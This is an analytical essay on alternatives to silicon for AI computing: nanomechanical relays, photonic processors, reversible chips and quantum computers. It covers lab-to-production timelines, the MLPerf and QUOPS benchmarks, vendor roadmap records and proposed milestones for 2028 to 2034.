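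In *An interconnect-free micro-electromechanical 7-bit arithmetic device for multi-operand programmable computing*, Zou, Yaqoob and colleagues (2023) built a device that counts how many of seven input bits are 1. Digital multipliers use circuits of this kind to add up partial results. Each input that is 1 shifts a beam's natural frequency by the same amount, so the frequency depends on the total. To get the last binary digit of the total, the team drives one beam at the four frequencies that correspond to totals of 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it vibrates strongly only if the total is odd. Two more beams give the other digits.

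The device took 16 milliseconds and used 20.7 picojoules per operation, and it worked for more than 3,000 cycles. In simulations, a version with beams 1.5 micrometres long took 240 nanoseconds and used 1.14 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation. An ordinary silicon circuit for this job has roughly 112 transistors. If a tenth of its wires switched at each step, at 24 attojoules each, it would use about 0.3 femtojoules. By that estimate, even the miniature mechanical version would use more energy than silicon and be hundreds of times slower.

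Beams are slow because their vibrations take many cycles to build up or die away. In *Turing complete mechanical processor via automated nonlinear system design*, Serra-Garcia (2019) simulated an 8-bit processor made of coupled vibrating parts and used it to find prime numbers. Each gate needed about 500 vibrations to settle, which takes half a microsecond at a gigahertz. The simulation left out manufacturing defects, which would give each part a slightly different frequency.

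Thermal noise affects these devices much more than it would affect stiff molecular joints. In *Programming nanomechanical computation with light*, Guo, Drost and colleagues (2026) used lasers to make one silicon beam act as any of six types of logic gate. The beam's strongest vibrations were only about six times as large as its thermal motion, and at its fastest natural speed, thermal noise caused most of the errors. The gate handled about 40 bits per second with at least 2 milliwatts of laser light. That is at least 50 microjoules per bit, about two trillion times the energy needed to charge a silicon wire. The team designed the experiment to test control and noise, not to save energy.

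Mechanical devices can also correct some errors themselves. In *Nanomechanical Error Correction*, Jin, Baker and colleagues (2025) stored a bit in three linked membranes that vibrate about 4 million times a second. When the team kicked one membrane, the resulting shift in its frequency and timing helped the driving signal restore its original motion. Kicks flipped the bit 22% of the time in a single membrane but only 0.63% of the time in the linked set, a 35-fold improvement. The lower rate appears to be based on only two failures, so the improvement could plausibly be from 10-fold to over 200-fold. The membranes respond in about 6 milliseconds, which is far too slow for a data centre.

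### Switches that touch

Nanoelectromechanical switches, also called relays, are closer to ordinary electronics. A voltage on a control electrode pulls a tiny beam until it touches a contact and lets current through. When the voltage drops, the beam springs back and leaves a gap that almost no current can cross.

A relay turns on and off much more sharply than a transistor, so in principle it could work at a very low voltage without leaking. In a 2015 review, Peschot and Qian cited circuit simulations in which miniature relays overcame silicon's limit on energy efficiency.

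In practice, the contacts tend to stick, so the beam needs a strong spring to pull free, which takes a higher voltage to bend. Li, Bleiker and colleagues (2025), in *Volatile and non-volatile nano-electromechanical switches*, made relays largely with a commercial chip process, and the best closed at 5.6 volts. Charging the same capacitance to that voltage takes 64 times as much energy as charging it to silicon's 0.7 volts.

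The actual energy use is even higher. Tang, Worsey and colleagues (2025) showed in *Energy Consumption in Micro- and Nanoelectromechanical Relays* that the usual formula omits some of the switching energy because the capacitance changes as the beam moves. They also found that current can leak through the material underneath, although none leaks across the open gap.

| Relay | Switching time | Cycles |
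|---|---|---|
| Li's relays with gold contacts | 0.1 to 1 microsecond (estimated) | 43 before one stuck |
| Best earlier relays that Li's team lists | not given | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Few-layer graphene relay | 40 nanoseconds (estimated) | not given |

*Graphene MEMS and NEMS*, the review that reports the graphene result, describes sticking as a common cause of failure. Li and colleagues blame their relay's short life on soft gold contacts and suggest harder materials. But a processor that switched 10 million times per second would use up a billion cycles in 100 seconds, and GPUs run 200 times faster than that.

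### Where moving parts make sense

A relay that switches once a second would take about 30 years to reach a billion cycles. Relays are therefore much better suited to jobs with little switching, such as disconnecting an idle part of a chip or setting how its wires connect. Li and colleagues mention relays that another group built into the wiring layers of a 16-nanometre silicon chip. In an AI chip, relays like these could reduce standby losses but would save little energy while the chip was busy.

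Sticking can even be useful. *Digital nanoelectromechanical non-volatile memory cell* (Kulsreshath et al., 2024) describes a memory cell built entirely from relays. One relay stores a bit without power by sticking to one of two contacts, and other relays read and write the bit. Such a cell could keep a sensor's settings for years without a battery.

Heat and radiation make transistors leak and fail, but affect a relay's air gap much less. *Theory, design and characterization of nanoelectromechanical relays for stiction-based non-volatile memory* says relays could work at 300 °C and withstand high radiation. *Nanoelectromechanical technology for radiation and temperature harsh environments* suggests using them in spacecraft, nuclear decommissioning and factory machinery, and presents software for designing whole relay circuits. In *Hardware Platform for Edge Computing Based on Nanoelectromechanical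 Relays*, Pamunuwa, Worsey and colleagues propose relay circuits for computing beside industrial equipment, where a device may be idle most of the time.

Moving parts could also be useful at very low temperatures, particularly inside quantum computers. *Cryogenic Performance Evaluation of Commercial SP4T Microelectromechanical Switch for Quantum Computing Applications* (2025) reports that a commercial micromechanical switch still worked normally after 100 million cycles at such temperatures. The experimenters also built NAND and NOR gates from these switches. Some devices stuck when they switched more than 100,000 times a second at 5 to 10 kelvin, so they would be better for routing signals than for fast logic. Serra-Garcia suggests using vibrating parts to read qubits, because they can give off as little as trillionths of a watt of heat, compared with tens of millionths for a transistor.

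Mechanical logic could also process a sensor's signal before it becomes electrical, because sound, pressure and acceleration already produce motion that a device can use directly. Researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere have shown that a sheet of linked silicon plates can distinguish certain spoken words using only the energy of the sound. Such a sensor could monitor sound without drawing electrical power and switch on a digital chip only when it detected the right word.

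## How long would a new technology take to reach data centres?

Any rival to silicon has to be developed from a laboratory device into a machine that data-centre operators can order by the thousand. Three recent changes in chip hardware took between 12 and 33 years to go from first demonstration to volume production. Even at the fastest of those rates, a technology that is a test chip in 2026 would reach volume production in 2038, two years too late to meet the standard of volume use by about 2036.

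### Three successes and a failure

| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-shaped transistors (FinFETs) | 1989 or 1999 | 2011–12 | 12 to 23 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Silicon photonic links | 1985 or 2004 | about 2016 | 12 to 31 |
| Josephson-junction logic | 1966 | never | IBM gave up after 17 |

The starting dates are debatable. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* traces the FinFET to a device that Hitachi engineers described in 1989. Chenming Hu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a version suited to mass production in 1999. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Hu recalled telling the industry in 2000 that production was about ten years away. Intel announced production in 2011.

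Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented his first EUV results in 1986 to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe them (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). The Dutch company ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, and products with EUV-made chips followed in 2019.

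*Roadmapping the Next Generation of Silicon Photonics* (Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2023) dates the first silicon photonic circuits to 1985. The first silicon modulator, which puts data onto a beam of light, came in 2004, according to *Integrating silicon photonics with complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor technologies* (Wan, He and colleagues, 2025). Intel's optical links reached volume production in August 2016, The Register reported that year. A smaller company, Luxtera, was already shipping similar modules by then, according to Gazettabyte's *Intel's 100-gigabit silicon photonics move*. Intel reports in *Silicon Photonics* that it has since shipped more than 8 million of the chips.

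Josephson junctions, the superconducting switches, looked at least as promising in their day. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) describes how Juri Matisoo at IBM showed in 1966 that one could switch in under a nanosecond. IBM's programme grew to about 125 people and $20 million a year. An internal study in 1980 estimated that Josephson chips might someday run three to six times as fast as silicon at the same power. One IBM physicist thought they would be three times as fast at most, which didn't justify the effort given the technical uncertainties. By 1983 the outlook was worse, because fixing errors would slow the circuits, their memory cells looked hard to shrink, and silicon had improved more than anyone expected when the work began. IBM cancelled the programme that September. A Japanese government project that ran from 1981 to 1989 reached the same conclusion.

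Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but Shalf (2020) makes a similar estimate in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*. He estimates that a new transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory to a commercial process, and that any new technology needs one to two decades of sustained research. He relies partly on the FinFET, so his estimate isn't independent of the table. One to two decades from 2026 is 2036 to 2046.

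Some of the candidates started earlier. A group at MIT ran a small neural network on a photonic chip in 2017, so photonic processors would reach volume production in 2029 at the fastest rate in the table and in 2050 at the slowest. Vaire tested its reversible chip, Ice River, in 2025, so reversible chips would reach volume production in 2037 at the fastest rate. Physicists built the first quantum logic gate in 1995, and quantum computers are still experimental three decades later. Nobody has made a molecular mechanical logic gate, so that technology has no date to count from yet.

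These dates may well be too early, because the successful technologies each improved only one part of a computer, whereas an optical or reversible processor changes how the calculation works.

### What fills the years

Much of the time goes on getting from one working device in a laboratory to billions of matching ones on each chip, with most of the factory's chips working. Hu said manufacturers had to keep the height and width of the fins uniform. Intel's first fins were 8 nanometres wide, too narrow for the lithography of the time to print directly, so engineers developed a way to form them from the edges of larger shapes. Hu thought the interaction between the transistor and circuit design was probably a bigger obstacle. He credited Intel's lead partly to having its designers and process engineers in the same company.

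New equipment can take longer still. An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin a second, and has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. The light source was the last major problem to be solved. In 2005, 19 years after Kinoshita's talk, a keynote speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Manufacturers had meanwhile found ways to keep using the older lithography, which made EUV less urgent. The older method works, but it is slower and more expensive. ASML estimates that it needs 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip that EUV can make in nine. ASML ran short of money shortly before EUV was ready, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to keep it going.

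Packaging is a large part of the problem with photonics. Silicon emits light poorly, so manufacturers bond a second material to it to make lasers. They must then line up optical fibres with waveguides less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Wan and colleagues say that this connection largely determines a link's losses, power use and packaging cost, and they name heat removal and yield as the main near-term bottlenecks. These problems remain in a product that has already sold in the millions.

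Optical links had the great advantage of delivering the same bits as a copper cable, so nobody had to rewrite a program. A photonic processor needs its own compiler to translate models into settings for the optics, and ways to handle analog errors. *AI-on-Chip Systems*, an opinion piece on a Springer Nature community site, argues that few buyers will switch without a transformative gain in performance per dollar, because programming tools such as PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA, and the data-centre supply chain, are so closely fitted to digital electronics. The IBM physicist who thought a threefold lead too small in 1980 reasoned in much the same way.

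Buyers also have good reason to wait. A company spending $38 billion on a one-gigawatt site will want to know that its machines will still work in five years. A new supplier can prove this only by running machines for a long time, which requires early customers.

### What an existing factory saves

If a technology uses a standard manufacturing process, its developers can skip building a factory, finding suppliers for new equipment and most of the work of raising yields. The time saved depends on how much else is new. Google designed its first TPU, had it manufactured and installed it in data centres in about 15 months, because only the arrangement of the circuits was new.

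Vaire's reversible chips are the closest to this case. The company can order improved versions of Ice River from an ordinary chip factory. If each round of design, manufacture and testing takes two years, Vaire could complete five by 2036. It still needs better design tools, logic that beats the best ordinary circuits, and customers. The planned resonator could also reduce Vaire's head start, because it relies on a vibrating part that standard chips don't contain.

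Photonic designs vary more, depending on their materials. Shekhar and colleagues rated how easily a commercial chip factory could make different kinds of optical modulator:

| What the modulator uses | Ease of integration | Possible use in optical computing |
|---|---|---|
| Doped silicon | Easy | Encoding inputs as light |
| Heaters | Easy | Setting weights, at the cost of constant power |
| Phase-change materials | Medium | Weights that hold without power |
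| Lithium niobate or barium titanate | Medium | Very fast inputs and weights |
| Moving parts | Medium | Low-power weights that change slowly |
| Polymers | Difficult | Fast, efficient inputs |

The optical parts that are easy to make hold processors back through their losses or power use, and better parts need extra manufacturing steps. Ren and colleagues used lithium niobate for the small optical core that reached 8 bits of precision. Lithium contaminates the equipment that makes transistors, so a factory has to add the material late in the process or on a separate chip. Suppliers also tend to make such materials on discs 150 millimetres across or smaller, while silicon wafers measure 200 or 300 millimetres, so bonding whole discs wastes part of each wafer.

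Rod logic can skip none of the steps, since it would need a new kind of factory.

### Does a successor arrive when silicon runs out?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long argued that the history of computing points to a faster change. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy through the twentieth century. The number kept rising through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his view, when one technology nears its limits, the pressure to keep improving draws money and talent into the next. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow the flat silicon chip.

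The slowdown in transistor scaling since the early 2000s is a partial test of how quickly a new technology could replace silicon. More than 20 years on, no other kind of device does a significant share of the world's computing. The industry responded with more processor cores, GPUs, specialised AI chips, FinFETs and stacked memory, all of them silicon. In Berkeley Lab's *CRD's Shalf Ponders the Future of HPC Architectures in ISC19 Keynote* (2019), Shalf said that no laboratory had demonstrated a clear replacement for the silicon transistor, so "we are already 10 years too late". In 2020 he predicted that specialised designs and better packaging would be the only hardware options for the coming decade, and this has held for the six years since.

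Kurzweil's supporters have two good replies. His curve measures computing per dollar, which is still rising by about 49% a year for AI chips. Silicon can also still improve, so a successor may not be due yet. Both replies defend the curve, but they weaken the case for any particular rival to silicon. Stacked silicon might keep the curve rising until 2036 and beyond. IBM's Josephson programme shows how hard it is to judge when the old technology will stop improving.

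Vacuum tubes and transistors were also made by mature industries before they took over computing. Tubes were in millions of radios before anyone built a computer from them, and transistors were used in hearing aids and portable radios before they replaced tubes in most computers. Of the four alternatives to silicon, only photonics has a comparable market, optical links, to learn from.

### If AI does the research

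The historical record reflects the pace of human researchers, and AI could work much faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes a feedback loop in which AI takes over the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and designs better chips. Existing factories make these chips, which provide more computing power to train and run better AI. That AI then designs still better chips.

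The loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the computing power it produces. Davidson and his co-authors cite historical data showing that each doubling of all hardware research inputs produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. They expect a smaller return when only the thinking grows, rather than all inputs, and as chips near physical limits, but still probably more than one doubling. They put the chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 65%, or 75% combined with AI that improves software. They call these numbers very rough and don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

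In this loop, training a new AI model takes about three months, fitting new technology into existing factories takes months, and producing a stock of the new chips takes many months more. The authors treat building new factories as a separate loop because it takes years. They expect AI to automate software research before chip research, partly because hardware experiments are physical and much of the know-how passes from expert to apprentice outside the AI companies.

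They also concede that advances in basic materials science take a very long time to reach chips, but argue that these drive only a small part of progress, so the loop needn't wait for them. That is reasonable for silicon, where a better design can often go straight into production, but much less reassuring for low-loss optical materials or molecular machines, which depend on basic materials science.

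AI has already begun to contribute to hardware. In May 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and that Google was building the change into a future TPU. The neural networks that Lavasani and colleagues tested in 2026 could work out the errors on the Helios quantum computer as fast as it ran. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find small quantum error-correcting codes suited to particular hardware. In optics, engineers use inverse design, in which a computer searches for a shape that produces the desired behaviour. Shekhar and colleagues think this could still shrink some components, but silicon waveguides can't get much narrower than their present 400 to 500 nanometres.

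These improvements in design and control show that AI can do useful hardware research, but they don't yet show that it can bring a new kind of device to market years sooner.

### The steps that thinking can't shorten

A wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, whatever the chip design. A standard ageing test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

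Research, like computing, can only speed up so much if some of its steps stay slow, as Amdahl argued for computers. The table shows when a 2026 test chip would reach volume production if AI made the thinking ten times faster but everything physical took as long as before.

| Share of the time that goes on thinking | If it would have taken 12 years | If it would have taken 33 years |
|---|---|---|
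| A quarter | 2035 | 2052 |
| Half | 2033 | 2044 |
| Three quarters | 2030 | 2037 |

Nobody has measured these shares, so the table only shows how much depends on them. A technology that can follow the FinFET's path could meet the 2036 deadline in every row, while one that needs an effort like EUV would miss it in all of them. The physical part might also shrink, because good simulations let researchers skip experiments that would have failed, and a company with enough money can run many experiments at once.

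The same AI would also improve silicon. AlphaEvolve's circuit went into a conventional chip, and the agent sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. At a dinner hosted by Google's Jeff Dean and David Patterson in April 2026, 20 people from universities and companies discussed computing in 2035. They conjectured that the world will do 10,000 times as much AI inference within five years, with a factor of 50 from better algorithms, 50 from specialised hardware and systems, and 4 from more data centres (SIGARCH, 2026). According to the published summary, AI should help achieve the hardware gain by automating the design of specialised chips. Hardware would have to improve 2.2-fold a year, whereas its energy efficiency has recently improved 1.4-fold a year. The conjecture was informal, though, and the two rates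 don't measure quite the same thing.

Faster research would bring silicon to its limit sooner. In 8-bit arithmetic, silicon's efficiency can improve about 120-fold, which would take about 14 years at 40% a year. If AI doubled the pace, silicon would reach that limit in seven years, around 2033. After that, only the competing technologies could keep improving, which is the best reason to think AI would favour them in the end. But silicon would by then be 120 times as efficient as it is today. To be ten times better, a competing technology would have to be 1,200 times as efficient as today's silicon, instead of the 50 to 300 times needed if silicon improves at the expected pace.

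### Published forecasts

The boldest forecast for photonics is in *Optical Computing*, an undated page from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation. GESDA expects photonic hardware to become a mainstream AI technology within five years, and a popular way to run all kinds of models. The page mentions advanced processors that two start-ups had recently unveiled. If those are the Lightmatter and Lightelligence machines of April 2025, the five years end around 2030. Photonic processors would then have to go from small demonstrations to widespread use in about half the time that silicon photonic links took after the first modulator. GESDA also calls catching up with silicon "an enormous engineering and financial challenge", and puts general-purpose photonic computing 25 years away.

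Shalf's long-term goal was a device beyond silicon that uses about one attojoule per operation, a millionth of what devices used in 2020. He thought this would take 10 to 20 years, which means between 2030 and 2040. Vaire is aiming for a 4,000-fold gain between 2035 and 2040. The San Francisco group's published summary doesn't mention photonic, quantum, reversible or mechanical hardware. None of these forecasts includes a probability or the share of AI computing that the new hardware would do, so even in 2036 people could disagree about which of them came true.

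## What evidence would show that one of them is on track?

Forecasts that give no probability or market share are hard to check, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as progress. The four alternatives to silicon are very different machines, but each has to climb the same ladder of evidence to reach data centres:

1. A working device: the basic part, such as a gate or an optical core, computes correctly in a measured experiment.
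2. A working system: a complete machine, with memory, control and a power supply, runs real programs.
3. A whole-system gain on a standard task: the machine uses less electricity or money than the best silicon on sale, at the same accuracy.
4. An independent repeat: people with no stake in the result measure the same gain.
5. Repeat orders from large buyers: a first order may be an experiment, but a second suggests that the machine was worth its price.
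6. Volume production: the maker can supply machines by the thousand.

| Technology | Highest step reached by December 2026 | What it needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Optical links | Volume production | Wider use inside the chip package |
| Photonic processors | Working system | A measured gain over a current GPU |
| Quantum computers | Working system | A gain on a useful task |
| Reversible chips | Working device | A complete processor |
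| Relays and vibrating beams | Working device | A complete processor |
| Molecular mechanical logic | None | A single gate |

Two German computer centres, one of them using government money, installed Q.ANT's photonic processors before anyone had published a comparison with a current GPU. The installations are evidence that the processors work, but not that they improve on GPUs.

Newer optical links are also less developed than the established ones. Lightmatter (2026) has shown its in-package optics built into trays for network switches and AI servers. Google's mirror-based optical switches have 136 ports and already work in data centres, while the chip-based switch in Downing (2026), *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*, is a laboratory prototype with eight ports.

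### MLPerf

The best existing test of a whole-system gain is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLPerf Training measures how quickly a machine trains a model to a target accuracy, and MLPerf Inference measures how quickly it runs trained models. MLCommons (2025) describes the inference tests as architecture-neutral, so a photonic or reversible machine could enter.

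In the main category, entrants run the same models and must typically come within 1% of the reference accuracy. Lightmatter's photonic processor, which reached 97.8% of the digital accuracy on a small image network, would have missed that target. The models are also much larger now. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) lists language models with 70 billion, 120 billion and 671 billion weights in the September 2026 round.

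No photonic or reversible chip appears in published accounts of the 2026 MLPerf inference rounds. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* names AMD, Nvidia and Intel as the chipmakers in the April round, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) names the same three for September.

A company's absence from a round proves little, because entry is voluntary. Google left its current TPU out of the April round, and AMD skipped that month's DeepSeek-R1 test, then ranked first on it in September with 512 GPUs. But a start-up with a tenfold lead would have a strong reason to enter, since a good result would help its sales more than a press release would.

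Energy results are much rarer than speed results. The September 2025 round of the MLPerf inference tests had 27 entrants but only two power submissions, one from Lenovo for a data-centre machine and one from GATEOverflow for a small device, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). For an official power measurement, a meter records the electricity the whole machine draws during the run. This would include the power used by lasers, converters and cooling fans, which chip-level figures often omit. A slow but energy-efficient machine would need this measurement to show its advantage.

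The choice of task matters too. In September's inference tests, a system with 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than Nvidia's GB300. Two months later, Koparkar (2026), who works for Nvidia, reported in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Rubin did over ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation when running AI agents in a new test, MLPerf Endpoints. Much of the larger gain probably came from memory, links and software. A challenger should therefore name its task before the test and compare itself with the newest silicon on that task.

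### A score for quantum computers

MLPerf can't test quantum computers because they can't run its models. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test called QUOPS, which measures the largest calculation a machine can complete and how fast it runs.

The machine runs random circuits of different sizes. Each single-qubit rotation counts as one operation and each two-qubit gate as two. To check the results without simulating the circuit, the team uses versions that run forwards and then undo themselves, so a perfect machine would return to a known state. A circuit size passes if the signal that survives the noise averages at least 61%. The score is the largest size that passes, excluding circuits so narrow or shallow that an ordinary computer could easily simulate them.

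| Machine or problem | Score | Operations per second | Qubits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow | 216 | 20 million | 6 of 105 |
| IBM's ibm_boston | 204 | 310,000 | 6 of 156 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 1,504 | 303 | 16 of 98 |
| Helios with error correction | 40 | 4.9 | 4 logical |
| Needed to factor a 2,048-bit number | 250 million | 5,700 | 1,399 logical |
| Needed for FeMoco | 340 million | 800 | 1,459 logical |

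At the speeds in the last two rows, each problem would take about five days. Helios is already within a factor of three of the speed needed for FeMoco, the chemistry test case, but its score is over 200,000 times too low. The team includes Quantinuum staff, and Quantinuum's machines scored highest, though Willow is far faster.

Proctor and colleagues estimate that scores have doubled about every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At those rates, scores would be high enough for useful problems between 2050 and 2070. Without error correction, physical errors would stop the growth long before then, and the team would be surprised by a score much above 10,000. Error correction removes that ceiling, but the simple code tested on Helios currently uses more operations than it saves. The first error-corrected machine to beat every uncorrected one would therefore be a clear sign of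 progress.

### When is a logical qubit good enough?

Companies also advertise logical qubits, but the term covers very different achievements. In The Quantum Insider's *How to Benchmark Logical Qubit Claims* (2026), Jérémie Guillaud of Alice & Bob complains that they are hard to compare without a common benchmark. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026), by Troyer and Nayak of Microsoft and Martinis of the start-up Qolab, sets four conditions.

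| Condition | Helios in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Error correction runs repeatedly throughout the calculation | Partly: 20 rounds on a stored qubit |
| The qubit supports every kind of gate, with errors decoded as the machine runs | Not in the record experiment |
| Adding physical qubits lowers the error rate predictably | Yes: about 12-fold per step |
| There is a credible way to make hundreds or thousands of such qubits | Not yet shown |

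The last condition is the weakest test, because people can disagree about what is credible. Troyer and colleagues also give numbers that are easier to check. They expect the simplest useful calculations to need over 100 logical qubits with about one error in 10¹⁰ operations, and the hardest to need over 1,000 qubits with one error in 10¹⁵. Helios's record of five errors per million rounds is about 50,000 times too high even for the simplest calculations.

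### DARPA's 2033 deadline

The US defence research agency, DARPA, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It counts a machine as useful if the value of its calculations exceeds their cost.

Companies can receive up to $1 million in Stage A to describe a plausible machine, and up to $15 million in Stage B to plan the research and identify the risks. In Stage C, which pays up to $300 million, a government team checks whether the machine can be built as designed and would work. DatacenterDynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase* says the checks cover components, subsystems and algorithms.

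Six companies were in Stage C in October 2026: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. The last two came through an earlier pilot programme. The stages don't rank existing machines. Quantinuum had the best QUOPS score but was in Stage B, and Google was in Stage A.

DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. It has seen their confidential plans, so its opinion deserves some weight. But for QUOPS scores to reach the level needed for useful problems in the early 2030s, they would have to grow about four times as fast as they have so far. DARPA's definition of usefulness also doesn't involve AI, so a machine that earned back its cost by designing catalysts would pass even if it couldn't speed up neural networks.

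### Signals that mislead

Several common kinds of news say little about whether a technology is on track:

- Efficiency figures without lasers or converters leave out parts that the machine can't run without.
- Comparisons with old GPU results go out of date quickly. Nvidia reports that the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-R1 rose up to 2.7-fold in six months on the same hardware and power, through better software.
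- Qubit counts without error rates don't show how many qubits can work together. Willow has 105 but got its best score with six.
- Tasks chosen because they are hard to simulate often have no other use, and a better classical program can catch up, as eight GPUs did with IBM's 2026 experiment.
- Funding rounds measure investors' expectations. In December 2026 the photonics company Ceres announced $65 million and up to 100 times the efficiency of electronic processors. GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) points out that it named no comparison machine and gave no whole-system measurement.
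- Company roadmaps mix easy promises with hard ones, and a company can quietly drop a goal.

### How often do quantum companies keep their promises?

Quantum companies have published enough dated promises that their record can be checked. Quantum Outpost's *Vendor Roadmap Tracker*, last updated in May 2026, covers 12 companies and lists 63 promises that had come due. By its count, the companies kept 41 on time (65%) and six late or with caveats, missed eight, and dropped or weakened eight. Quantinuum kept all five of its promises on time, IBM six of nine, and Rigetti two of eight. The tracker is a small site with no clear author, and some of its verdicts are matters of opinion.

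The average overstates how often the most important milestones are met on time. Quantum Outpost notes that IBM mostly meets its targets for the number of qubits, but its error-correction milestones have slipped. A useful machine also depends on several milestones in a row. If each had an independent 65% chance of being met on time, the chance of meeting three in a row on time would be only 27%.

The boldest targets are either not yet due or hard to judge. According to Quantum Computing Report, PsiQuantum promised in 2024 to have a machine with a million physical qubits in Brisbane by 2027, but Quantum Outpost had found no public demonstration of the company's hardware by May 2026. IBM (2025) expected the first demonstrations of quantum advantage on its computers by the end of 2026. It announced one in July, but whether that met the target depends on what counts as an advantage.

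Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* is more favorable, listing 27 milestones as delivered, 21 as pending and only two as slipped. But many of the delivered milestones are dated to when the company announced its success, so the list records achievements and can't show how often companies miss their targets.

### Milestones for 2028, 2031 and 2034

The thresholds below are judgements, not industry targets. They work backwards from a tenfold lead over silicon in 2036, and assume that silicon itself becomes 12 times as efficient by then. If a rival draws level in 2028 and its lead grows steadily, the lead has to increase by a third every year:

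| Year | Silicon's efficiency (2026 = 1) | Rival's lead over silicon that year | Rival's efficiency (2026 silicon = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.6 | None | 1.6 |
| 2031 | 3.5 | 2.4-fold | 8 |
| 2034 | 7.3 | 5.6-fold | 41 |
| 2036 | 12 | 10-fold | 120 |

If silicon improves faster or slower, the last column changes but the required lead doesn't. A sudden breakthrough could let a late starter catch up, although buyers would still need time to test the machines. Repeat orders in 2034 would leave two years to reach volume production, which is enough only if existing factories can make the chips. If a technology needs its own factory, construction would have to start by about 2032, assuming it took as long as TSMC's in Arizona.

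| Technology | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic processors | A complete server matches the best GPU server in electricity per token on an MLPerf language model | A 2.4-fold lead, confirmed by an outside laboratory | A 5.6-fold lead, and repeat orders large enough to fill a 100-megawatt site |
| Reversible chips | A multiplier uses half the energy of the best ordinary one made in the same process, including its power supply | A complete AI processor has a 2.4-fold lead, confirmed by an outside laboratory | The same as for photonic processors |
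| Quantum computers | An error-corrected machine scores above 10,000 on QUOPS | A score of 2 million, and a published algorithm that would beat GPUs on an important AI task | A score of 340 million, and that AI task done for a fifth of the cost on GPUs |
| Molecular mechanical logic | One gate works a million times at room temperature | An automated process builds a million-gate processor | A factory makes 20,000 processors a second |

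Photonics can be tested first as a whole system because its machines are the most advanced. Q.ANT plans to launch commercial systems in the second half of 2027, which leaves a year to measure them before the end of 2028. If a GPU shares the work, the fair comparison is with the same GPU working alone. Photonics would look less promising if nobody had published how much electricity a complete machine uses per token by the end of 2028, or if the machines matched GPUs only at lower accuracy.

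The width of the optical core is an earlier sign. Ceres says its core is 256 numbers wide. With the converter and amplifier energies that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assumed, that width would allow 13 to 26 TOPS/W before counting the energy for lasers, weights or memory. That is at most 2.6 times Rubin's efficiency at 8 bits. If by 2031 no core wider than 1,000 numbers works at 8 bits and converters haven't become several times more efficient, a tenfold lead in 2036 won't be achievable.

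For reversible chips, the test is a multiplier, because AI needs multiplication most, and the date is 2028, because Vaire plans a competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. The multiplier should save at least half the energy, because the two-wire circuits need about twice as many transistors. Another comparison with an abrupt power supply, like Ice River's, wouldn't pass. The test should also state the clock speed, because if the saving disappears above about 100 megahertz, an operator would need about 20 times as many chips to match a GPU's speed.

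The later targets require more than efficient logic. Moving data also takes energy, so even if the logic used none, a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200 would be only 5.6 times as efficient, which happens to equal the 2034 target. Reversible computing won't reach a tenfold gain unless Vaire or a competitor can also recover energy from wires and memory by 2031.

The quantum target for 2028 is the score that uncorrected machines are unlikely to pass, and the target for 2034 is the score needed for FeMoco. The 2031 target is the score that a constant growth rate between those two would give. It is also close to 2.2 million, the highest score that Proctor and colleagues project for an error-corrected machine with up to 10,000 physical qubits. To meet all three targets, the score would have to double about every five months between 2028 and 2034.

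For quantum computing, the algorithm matters as much as the hardware. It should beat GPUs within two weeks of running time, including error correction, data loading and readout. Hoefler and colleagues used the same two-week limit. If nobody has found such an algorithm by 2031, even a machine that passes DARPA's test could help AI only indirectly, through chemistry and materials. The hardware would be off track if machines without error correction still held the QUOPS record at the end of 2028, or if larger error-correcting codes stopped reducing errors.

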